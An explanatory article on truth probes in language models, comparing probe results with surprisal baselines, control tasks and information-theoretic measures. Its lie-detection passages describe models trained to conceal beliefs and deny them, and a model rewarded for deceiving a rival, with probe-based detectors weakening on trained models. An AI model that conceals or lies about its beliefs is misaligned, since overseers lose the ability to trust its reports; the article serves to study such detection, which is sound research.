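# Surprisal Baselines for Claims About What Language Models Know

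## What does a truth probe measure, and what else might it be detecting?

A truth probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal states to separate true statements from false ones. Such probes often do well on statements that were not in their training data, and people commonly say this shows that the model "knows" which statements are false. That description may be wrong, because false statements also tend to be unusual text, and the probe may be detecting unusual wording instead of falsity. It is also ambiguous, because "knows" can express at least four claims, some of which need far more evidence than others.

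### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model is a program that takes the text so far, called the context, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example in which the context is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, one draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

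Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Jurafsky and Martin point out that nothing in this procedure enforces truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that a system can still track the truth as a means to some other goal, so they reject some sceptics' inference that a text predictor cannot know anything. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproduction and still produced creatures that track the truth in at least some domains. Whether language models do so is then an empirical question, and answering it requires looking inside them.

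A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through many processing steps called layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation, and has thousands of entries in current models. Information only flows forward through the text. In "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", the hidden state at "Zagreb" can't contain information about the word "Japan", but the hidden state at the end can contain information about the whole sentence, so truth probes usually take their input from the end of a statement.

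### How researchers build a truth probe

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a method that is still in use and applies it to LLaMA-2 models. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) applies a close variant to the larger and newer Llama 3.3 70B.

The first step is to collect statements with known truth values. Marks and Tegmark generated many of theirs from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and kept them simple and uncontroversial so that the models were very likely to have the relevant information. Sturgeon and colleagues took 800 true and 800 false statements from the same collection. The labels record whether each statement is true in the world, not whether the model says it is.

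Next, researchers run each statement through the model and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. Marks and Tegmark saved it at the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the most prominent differences between hidden states sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Sturgeon and colleagues used the final token and chose their layers partly by how well a probe worked on a set of statements left out of its training.

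The third step is to fit the probe. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state *h* by a weight and adds up the results. In logistic regression the output is

P(true | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure searches for the *w* and *b* that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. A simpler method needs no search. One averages the hidden states of the true statements, averages those of the false statements, and subtracts:

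*w* = μ(true) − μ(false).

One can then set the cut-off halfway between the two averages, measured along *w*, as *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) does for medical questions. With either method, *w* gives a direction in the space of hidden states, called the truth direction. A statement's score depends on how far along that direction its hidden state lies.

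Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions in the same data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel interference from the unrelated feature and so misses the direction that encodes truth, while the difference of means makes no such adjustment. In their experiments, the difference of means classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and intervening on the directions it found had more influence on the models' outputs.

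Finally, the probe is scored on statements it was not trained on. Accuracy is the share it puts on the correct side of the cut-off. Many papers instead use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a cut-off. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.95 and 0.90 and two false ones 0.80 and 0.70. Both true statements score higher than both false ones, so the AUROC is 1. With a cut-off at 0.5, however, the probe classifies all four statements as true, so its accuracy is 50%.

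Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks statements in almost exactly the wrong order, which takes as much information as ranking them correctly. Reversing the scores turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9.

### Surprisal and perplexity

The rival explanation of a probe's success needs a measure of how expected a text is. The usual one is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a token in its context:

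surprisal = −log *p*(token | context).

A token that the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0, and the value grows as the probability shrinks. The measure has a long history in the study of human reading, where, as *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) recounts, work by Hale in 2001 and Levy in 2008 established it as a predictor of how hard people find a word to process. For a whole text one can take the perplexity, which Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, define as the exponential of the mean surprisal:

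perplexity = exp(mean surprisal per token).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Croatia" a probability of 0.8 and "Japan" a probability of 0.0005 after "The city of Zagreb is in". With natural logarithms, the surprisals are 0.22 and 7.60. If each word is one token and the six words before the country, which are the same in both sentences, have a total surprisal of 18, the mean surprisal is 18.22 / 7 = 2.60 for the sentence about Croatia and 25.60 / 7 = 3.66 for the one about Japan. The perplexities are then about 13.5 and 38.8. "Croatia" is 1,600 times as probable as "Japan", but the perplexities differ by a factor of less than three because the mean spreads one surprising word over the whole sentence. The result of comparing a probe with text probability can therefore depend on which measure of probability is used, and the final token alone may be a much stronger baseline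 than the sentence average.

A sentence's surprisal also depends on the model and the context. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) note in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that different models give substantially different values for the same text, and that modest changes to the context can shift them considerably.

### Two explanations for the same score

"The city of Zagreb is in Croatia" is true and ends with an expected word, while "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" is false and ends with an unexpected one. A probe that gives the first sentence a high score and the second a low one may be responding to truth or to typicality, meaning how expected the text is regardless of its truth. Both explanations predict the same scores for this pair and for any number of pairs like it.

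Hidden states carry information about how surprising the preceding text was, although their role is to predict the next token. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a linear regression from hidden states to the length-adjusted log probability of the text so far recovered a substantial part of the variation, though not all of it. A linear truth probe on the same kind of hidden state could therefore be using that information, but this result does not show that truth probes do use it.

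Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probes may track coherence, or the likelihood of a statement appearing, rather than belief, though they are somewhat reassured by how well such probes generalise to other kinds of statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) lists a similar limitation, that truth is an idealised concept and may not be what the probes measure.

If two labels agree on every training example, fitting a probe to one is the same computation as fitting it to the other, and nothing in the training data can show which label the probe measures. Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone* and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer that the game prescribes, so a "truth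 probe" trained on those trials is equally a "prescribed answer probe". On rival trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposites.

The experiment used several models, among them a version of the open model Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive the rival every time. The probe trained on ally trials scored an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the last layer. One might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth. But probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the true bit was still there to decode. (These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the improvement. And since the prompt stated the bit, they may have been reading a stored copy of it.)

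The Zagreb problem has the same structure, with "expected" in place of "prescribed". If every true statement in a dataset is more expected than every false one, a classifier given only surprisal will get a perfect score, so a probe's perfect score is no evidence that it detects anything more. How closely probability follows truth varies between datasets, and the match is rarely this close, but the closer it is, the less we can learn from a high AUROC. Testing on held-out statements from the same template does not help, because it shows that the probe generalises but not which property it detects. It would help to report a surprisal baseline, which is the score achievable on the same true/false task from text probability alone, and to include test statements that are true but unexpected or false but expected.

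### Four claims in one word

Even if a probe has passed such tests and does respond to truth, it does not follow that the model knows that Zagreb is not in Japan. Saying that the model knows this could mean at least four different things.

The weakest claim is that truth can be *decoded*, meaning that a classifier trained on labelled examples can use the hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. A good probe score establishes that the hidden states contain this information, but not whether the model uses it. Jayabahu claims only that the secret bit can be decoded.

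Herrmann and Levinstein describe an internal representation of truth as a mechanism by which a model can tag a sentence as true or false and then use the tag to work out what to output. A probe score alone cannot show that a model *represents* truth in this sense, because it cannot show that the model uses what the probe detects. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* leaves open whether models use the signal that its probes pick up.

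Whether the model *believes* the statement false depends partly on what belief is. For Herrmann and Levinstein, a representation comes closer to a belief the better it meets several conditions, one of which is that the model uses it. Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires just in case assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough, a definition that *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman. Showing that a model has beliefs in this sense doesn't require finding a truth direction, so the four claims are not simply a sequence in which each depends on the one before. Beliefs can also be mistaken. If a model believed that Zagreb is in Japan, a perfect detector of its beliefs would mark that false sentence as believed, and would lose points on a test that uses the truth as its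 answer key.

Finally, saying that the model *knows* the statement is false implies that it is false, and most philosophers require more than that for knowledge. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) cites the standard references, which are Armstrong on the unreliability of beliefs and Gettier's 1963 argument that even a justified true belief may fall short of knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that no theory of knowledge is universally accepted and uses the word in its everyday sense. That is reasonable for the paper's purposes, but readers who see "the model knows" in a paper about probes usually have to work out which claim the experiment supports.

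### Why the difference matters for catching lies

Much of the interest in truth probes comes from the hope of catching a model when it lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, adopts a common definition of lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Its example is a model whose developers have trained it to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is not green. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to repeat the words by reflex, with no belief either way. A detector of false statements would flag the claim in all three cases, although only the first is a lie.

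A detector of unusual text would do worse at catching a model's lies. When a model lies, it samples the words from its own distribution, so they generally have fairly high probability in that context. If the prompt tells the model to lie about geography, "Japan" may well be the expected word after "The city of Zagreb is in". A probe that responds to unexpected wording could miss that lie, and might flag an honest statement that is true but unusual.

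To test lie detectors, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a settled assumption about the user's gender, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they held the belief they were denying. Three of the four detectors they tried used hidden states or output probabilities. On models prompted to lie, the median balanced accuracy of these three (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. They concluded that the lie detectors of the time could not support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported in *Telling FIBS* that probes trained on a much larger and more varied collection of falsehoods are highly effective in the same setting.

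## How closely does the probability of a sentence follow its truth?

A surprisal baseline can compete with a truth probe only if true statements tend to be more probable than false ones. They do, for two main reasons. First, most assertions in a model's training text are true, or at least their writers thought so. Second, true pairings of words recur. Many documents mention Zagreb and Croatia together, while false claims about which country Zagreb is in are spread over nearly two hundred countries, and hardly anybody makes any one of them. A model that has learned to predict such text will give "Croatia" a high probability after "The city of Zagreb is in", whether or not it has anything that should be called knowledge.

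In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) briefly notes the same ambiguity. "Paris" is more probable than "Tokyo" after "The capital of France is" because the model has learned that Paris is the capital, or at least because "Paris" appears more often at the end of such statements.

### Where probability and truth part

Language models learn from what people write, and people don't report facts in proportion to how often they hold. A true statement can be improbable because few people have a reason to make it. For example, "Snow has fallen in the Sahara" is true, but "Sahara" is an unexpected word in that position. The popular misconception "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is probable because people have repeated it so often.

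Negation reverses the truth of a sentence but does little to change which words tend to appear together. "The city of Zagreb is not in Japan" is true, but few people would write it, and "Japan" is still an unusual word to find with "Zagreb". The false sentence "The city of Zagreb is not in Croatia" ends with a word that often appears with "Zagreb". Marks and Tegmark found that likelihood can be anti-correlated with truth on negated statements.

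Numerical comparisons cause a different problem. "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-eight" and "Fifty-eight is larger than sixty-one" contain the same words, and probably neither is common in any corpus. A capable model may work out the comparison and give the true sentence a higher probability. But the probability of a number also depends on how common it is, so a false comparison that ends in "one hundred" could be more probable than a true one that ends in "ninety-seven".

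A true sentence can also have a low probability because its wording is unusual. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1, so every way of expressing the right answer takes probability away from the others. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Surface Form Competition* with the question of which nation in North America has the most people. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", which means the same thing, "Canada" came out ahead. Unusual word order can have a similar effect. "In Croatia is the city of Zagreb" is as true as the ordinary version, but much less expected.

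### Four ways to score a statement

How often these exceptions matter depends partly on how one turns token probabilities into a score for a statement. Adding up the surprisals of all the tokens gives the negative log probability of the whole sentence. This penalises long sentences, so many researchers use the mean per token instead. One can also use only the surprisal of the deciding word, the word that makes the statement true or false.

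Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction for completions that are rare everywhere. One measures the probability of the completion *y* in its full context, and again after a short neutral prompt that sets only the type of answer:

corrected score = log *p*(*y* | full context) − log *p*(*y* | neutral prompt).

A high score means that the context has made the completion much more probable than it would otherwise be.

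The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. For example, "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou" is true, and "The capital of Burkina Faso is Paris" is false. Their shared opening might have seven tokens with a total surprisal of 21.0. In a small model trained on little text about Burkina Faso, "Ouagadougou" might be four tokens with surprisals of 4.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, totaling 5.0, and "Paris" might be one token with a surprisal of 4.2. After the neutral prompt "The capital is", the totals for the two city names might be 12.0 and 2.5, respectively. These numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

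| Scoring rule | "Ouagadougou" (true) | "Paris" (false) | Which statement scores better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed surprisal | 21.0 + 5.0 = 26.0 | 21.0 + 4.2 = 25.2 | The false one |
| Mean surprisal per token | 26.0 / 11 = 2.36 | 25.2 / 8 = 3.15 | The true one |
| Surprisal of the deciding word | 5.0 | 4.2 | The false one |
| Corrected score (higher is better) | 12.0 − 5.0 = 7.0 | 2.5 − 4.2 = −1.7 | The true one |

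The total surprisal of the sentence and the surprisal of the deciding word have to agree here, because the sentences are identical up to that word and nothing follows it. They can disagree when the deciding word comes earlier. In "Paris is the capital of Burkina Faso", the probability of "Paris" can't depend on the words after it, so any effect of the falsehood appears in the surprisal of "Burkina".

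Mean surprisal per token gives the right answer here, but for a poor reason. After the first token of "Ouagadougou", the other three are nearly certain, so they lower the mean whether the sentence is true or false.

The corrected score has a better justification. Mentioning Burkina Faso makes "Ouagadougou" about 1,100 times as probable and "Paris" less than a fifth as probable. But the score measures how strongly the context and the completion are associated, which is not the same as truth. Bobo-Dioulasso is the country's second-largest city, and its name is rare in most other contexts. If its surprisal were 7.0 in the sentence and 15.0 after the neutral prompt, its corrected score would be 8.0, which is higher than the real capital's.

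Holtzman and colleagues compared the three rules on multiple-choice questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the corrected score did best most often, but not always. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, was 33.2% with the summed score, 43.8% with the mean score and 58.0% with the corrected score. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the continuation of a passage, the same scores gave 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5%. A baseline that ignores the question is also worth running, because on a set of yes/no questions a mid-sized GPT-3 reached 62.2% when it scored the answers without the passage or the question, slightly more than under any of the three rules (60.3% to 61.1%).

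Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still have to choose a rule. Katz points out that a widely used evaluation program has log-likelihood as its standard way of scoring answers across hundreds of benchmarks. Two studies from 2025, described below, used the same set of sentences about events, but one took the mean over the completion and the other summed over the whole sentence. Anyone who reports a surprisal baseline should say which rule it uses and preferably try several.

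### One number with several causes

No scoring rule can reveal why a statement is surprising. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) showed this for grammar in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. In their paper, "impossible" means ungrammatical, so the result is not directly about truth. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending of each in four ways. In this example, they replaced "cold water" with "cold beer", which is merely less frequent; "water cold", which is ungrammatical; "cold tears", which is a strange thing to crave; and "cold laptops", which makes no sense as a drink.

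In all eight models, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the nonsensical endings raised surprisal significantly more than the ungrammatical ones. The merely strange endings were statistically indistinguishable from the ungrammatical ones in seven models and more surprising in the eighth. If surprisal were a good measure of grammaticality, the ungrammatical endings should have raised it most. Leivada and colleagues argue that earlier studies found a close link between surprisal and grammaticality because their sentence pairs contained only one kind of fault. By the same reasoning, surprisal will look like a measure of falsity in a dataset whose sentences differ only in whether they are true.

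Brain researchers met this problem much earlier. The N400 is a negative shift in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and it tends to be larger for unexpected words. False sentences often produce a large N400, which could be because they are false or because their wording is unexpected. Negation can separate the two explanations. Fischler and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, found a larger N400 for true sentences like "A robin is not a vehicle" than for false ones like "A robin is not a bird". The response followed the mismatch between the nouns. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, used negations that people would have a reason to say, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", and found a larger N400 for false words. So the N400 seems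 to follow truth when the context makes the true word expected. The analogy with language models is loose, because their surprisal only roughly measures what people expect. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared three small models with the words that people chose to complete about 3,000 sentences, and the best correlation was 0.452.

### Frequency and co-occurrence

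A word's surprisal depends partly on how common the word is and how often it appears near the other words in the sentence. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's \`Factual' Predictions* (2022) describes a way to separate the influence of these two factors on a model's factual answers from the influence of the facts. For each question, the method compares the model's prediction with the true answer, the word that most often appears with the subject, and the word that most often appears in that sentence pattern. Frédéric Chopin, for example, was born in the village of Żelazowa Wola. A model that relied on which places appear with Chopin's name might answer "Warsaw" or "Paris", and a model that relied on the pattern "was born in" might name a large city unconnected to him. If a person was born in the city they are famous for living in, the test can't distinguish a model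 that relies on which places appear with the person's name from one that knows the birthplace.

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models can learn both co-occurrence statistics and factual associations, and that they hold the two in different layers. Co-occurrence statistics are easy to learn from narrative text but don't support much beyond simple question answering. Factual associations also help with indirect questions and with questions that require combining several facts. This suggests following up a low surprisal with questions that require using the fact. If a model gives "Croatia" a high probability after "The city of Zagreb is in" but fails such questions, it may have learned little more than that the two names appear together.

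Judgments of truth can also depend on how common a property is. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) collected 208 general statements, such as "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers". People accept both, but agree much less with the second when it is rephrased as "because they are airplanes, airplanes have passengers". On a scale from −3 to 3, its average rating fell from 1.8 to 0.6, while the same rephrasing lowered the rating for wings only from 2.9 to 2.6.

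Hu and colleagues tested six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, by treating the similarity between a model's vectors for the thing and the property as its judgment of truth. All six were sensitive to how common the property was, and once the analysis controlled for this, the difference between properties like wings and properties like passengers largely disappeared. They questioned two later models directly. With the same control, the distinction was barely detectable in GPT-3.5's ratings (*t* = 2.05) but clear in GPT-4's (*t* = 5.18). This experiment did not measure surprisal, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Still, it suggests that models' answers may depend less on frequency as models improve, so a weakness of small models may not persist in large ones.

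### Impossible and merely improbable events

Sentences about events give a more direct test of what probability measures, because an event can be unusual without being impossible. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) compared pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order, so word frequency alone could not explain a preference. In 128 pairs, the reversed sentence described something impossible, as when "The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The laptop bought the teacher". Five models gave the sensible version a higher probability in 93% to 98% of these pairs, and people rated it more plausible in all of them. In another 129 pairs, the reversed sentence was only unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". The models gave the more plausible version a higher probability in 74% to 84% of these, and people favoured it in 95%.

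In all those pairs, however, the better sentence described a typical event, so a model could do well by favouring typical events even if it couldn't tell what is possible. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) therefore separately varied whether an event was possible, whether it was typical, and whether the deciding word was related to the rest of the sentence. One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". "Doctor" makes the event possible and typical, and "guest" makes it possible but atypical. "Medication" and "stamp" both make it impossible, but only "medication" is related to cures and diseases.

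Each comparison tested several dozen models, trained only to predict text, on 154 English pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the possible sentence had the higher probability in the following shares of pairs.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Possible sentence more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Typical and related ("doctor") | Unrelated ("stamp") | 100% |
| Typical and related ("doctor") | Related ("medication") | 98.1% |
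| Atypical and unrelated ("guest") | Unrelated ("stamp") | 79.4% |
| Atypical and unrelated ("guest") | Related ("medication") | 31.0% |

In the last comparison, where guessing would give 50%, the model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability more than two-thirds of the time. Every model did worse than chance on these English pairs, with scores from 16.8% to 42.6%. Size did not help in the Pythia family, whose models differ mainly in their number of parameters. The smallest model (14 million parameters) scored 29.7% and the largest (12 billion) scored 29.0%, although the largest was far better at telling typical events from impossible ones.

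Michaelov and colleagues then estimated how much each property of the deciding words affected the results while holding the others constant. A model was more often right when the possible word was typical, related to the context or common, and more often wrong when the impossible word had these properties. Word frequency improved the fit of the analysis more than either relatedness or typicality did. The study covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something that only a living thing can do. But the findings probably extend to factual statements, where a surprisal baseline's score should depend on how the false versions were chosen. "Zagreb is in Serbia" should be harder to identify as false by surprisal than "Zagreb is in Japan", because "Serbia" often appears near "Zagreb".

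*Shades of Zero* (2025) seems at first to show the opposite. It uses 70 sentence openings with increasingly strange endings, such as chilling a drink using ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". In five models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, mean surprisal rose at each step from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable. Word frequency does not fully explain this, since the inconceivable endings were on average more common in text than the others. A model based on counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens failed to separate the four categories.

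The two results are compatible because *Shades of Zero* did not deliberately pair odd but possible endings with impossible ones that fit the topic. Surprisal can separate categories on average and still fail badly on pairs chosen to be misleading. The study also found that surprisal does not simply measure how likely people think an event is. When people rated likelihood from 0 to 100, impossible events averaged 5.0 and inconceivable ones 4.2, and the difference was not significant. A sentence about baking a cake inside a sigh is stranger than one about baking a cake inside a freezer, even though the two events are about equally unlikely.

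A model's output probabilities may also blur distinctions that its hidden states contain. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) took the sentences from *Shades of Zero* and, for each pair of categories, averaged the differences between the hidden states of paired sentences. This gave them a direction for each distinction, much as the difference of means gives a truth direction. They used these directions to classify sentence pairs from three other collections. Some pairs were deliberately misleading, like "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" and the same sentence with "traveler" instead of "microscope".

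In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or outperformed summed sentence probability, sometimes by a wide margin, and this held for the misleading pairs too. In smaller models the results were mixed, and probability was better at separating probable sentences from inconceivable ones. The comparison is slightly uneven because Lepori and colleagues used labelled examples to find the directions and choose the layers, while the probability rule needed no labels.

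## What do control tasks and selectivity rule out?

Lepori and colleagues needed labelled examples to find their directions, as almost every truth probe does. This raises an objection unrelated to typicality. A classifier with enough adjustable weights can memorise the labels in its training data, so a good score may reflect the classifier more than the language model. Control tasks test for this reasonably well, but people sometimes draw stronger conclusions than the results support.

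### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed control tasks for probes of grammar. In their main example, part-of-speech tagging, a probe takes the hidden state of one word and predicts which of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, fits the word in that sentence. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. If "run" gets the adjective tag, every "run" in the corpus counts as an adjective, whatever its role in the sentence. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can do well only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that memorises well can get a high score.

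They trained the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The hidden states came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
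| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the largest probe has more than a million. The extra weights raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The largest probe could therefore have reached most of its 97.3% accuracy by memorizing each word's usual tag, although these figures don't show that it did. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered its accuracy on the real task, which suggests that most of its capacity was unnecessary.

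Even the linear probe memorised a lot, and linear truth probes often have far fewer training examples. Sturgeon and colleagues' collection has 1,600 statements, while a hidden state of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 entries. With more entries than statements, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Only accuracy on the test statements can therefore count as evidence.

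### Can one separate the probe from what it reads?

Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that hidden states encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject this as a false dichotomy. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state *R* reduces uncertainty about the label *T*:

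I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing a variable can't add information about anything else. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence *S*, so they can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. If no two sentences ever produce exactly the same hidden state, they can't contain less either, because one could in principle work back from the hidden state to the sentence. Therefore

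I(*T*; *R*) = I(*T*; *S*).

On this view, a probe that "learns the task" has simply extracted information that was already there, and the most accurate probe available, however complex, is always the best choice because it gives the closest estimate.

Given the geography of Europe, the sentence "The city of Zagreb is in Croatia" determines its own truth value. Even in a model with random weights, the hidden state determines the sentence, so it also contains complete information about whether the sentence is true. One could decode the sentence and check it against an atlas. In this sense, hidden states contain information about truth in every model, trained or not. Researchers who use truth probes usually want to know whether training has made truth easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation and recommend that future work define ease of extraction rigorously,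 but they don't attempt a definition themselves.

They also criticise control tasks directly. Tagging is difficult because words can be ambiguous, as "love" can be a noun or a verb. A control task removes this ambiguity by giving each word a fixed tag, so the best solution is a lookup table with no learned weights. They also see no reason to penalise memorising, because knowing a language includes having memorised its words. This last objection seems weaker for truth probes. If a probe has memorised Zagreb's location from its own training labels, its score is not evidence about the language model.

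An alternative to control tasks is to keep the real task and give the probe less information. One study compared hidden states from multilingual BERT with fixed word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. For part-of-speech tagging, the hidden states gave a higher estimate of information in only five of eleven languages. Replacing the word vectors with surprisal in this comparison leads to conditional probing.

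Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, dispute the premise that random labels isolate the probe. If the probe alone were responsible for control accuracy, it should score about the same on any hidden states. But when they replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a small neural network. They also tried a method without a separate classifier, which trains vectors to put before the text so that the language model itself outputs the tag. Control accuracy for this method fell from 74.5% to 7.7%.

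Which method was best depended on the baseline. On the trained GPT-2, prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods (19.8, against 24.4 and 40.8). But it learned the least from the random model, where it scored 13.1% on the real tags, compared with 12.6% for always choosing the most common tag.

I(*T*; *R*) doesn't account for such differences, but they already appear in Hewitt and Liang's own results. With the second layer of ELMo, the linear probe's accuracy on random tags was 65.2% instead of 71.2%, and they suggest that words are harder to identify from that layer. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the hidden states. It is still useful for comparing two probes on the same hidden states, but the control score doesn't measure the probe alone.

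### Measuring effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure how easily a probe can extract a property. Suppose that Alice has both the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version of the method, she sends the first block of true/false labels at one bit each. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, in which each label costs

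−log₂ *p*(label | hidden state) bits.

They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue. The total is called the description length.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 statements, and that after the first 100 the probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. Each of the remaining 900 labels adds about 0.15 bits to the 100 bits for the first 100, for a total of about 237 bits. A probe that could only memorise would do no better than chance on new statements, so its total would stay near 1,000 bits no matter how well it fitted the old ones.

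Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was only somewhat higher with real tags than with random ones (97.5% against 91.9%), but the description length was much shorter (96 kilobits against 515). On the word vectors that ELMo takes as input, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description length was also greater (302 kilobits against 173). They tried ten probe designs on those vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of the designs, but description length was greater for the random tags with all ten.

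Another common baseline is an untrained model. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that probes on an untrained network scored only 3 percentage points below probes on their best trained network at part-of-speech tagging. When they cut the probes' training data to 1%, the untrained network did worse than every trained one, and even worse than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. They suspected that, with plenty of data, the probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words. Consistent with this, neighbouring words were easier to identify from the untrained network's hidden states than from any trained network's.

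A truth probe should also do much better on a trained model than on an untrained one, but that comparison can't separate truth from typicality, because a model also learns which words are likely during training. An untrained model hasn't learned that "Croatia" is a likely way to continue "The city of Zagreb is in" or that it is the correct one.

### Control tasks for true and false statements

The first step in building a control task for a truth probe is to decide what gets the random label. The table is for a dataset with several statements about each city and each country.

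| What gets a fixed random label | What the probe has to recognise | What a high control score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Each statement | A statement it has already seen | Duplicates shared by the training and test sets |
| Each subject ("Zagreb") | The city | The probe could be remembering which cities' statements are usually true |
| Each object ("Croatia") | The country | The probe could be remembering which countries usually appear in true statements |
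| Each pair ("Zagreb" and "Croatia"), in several wordings | The pair | The probe could be remembering individual facts |

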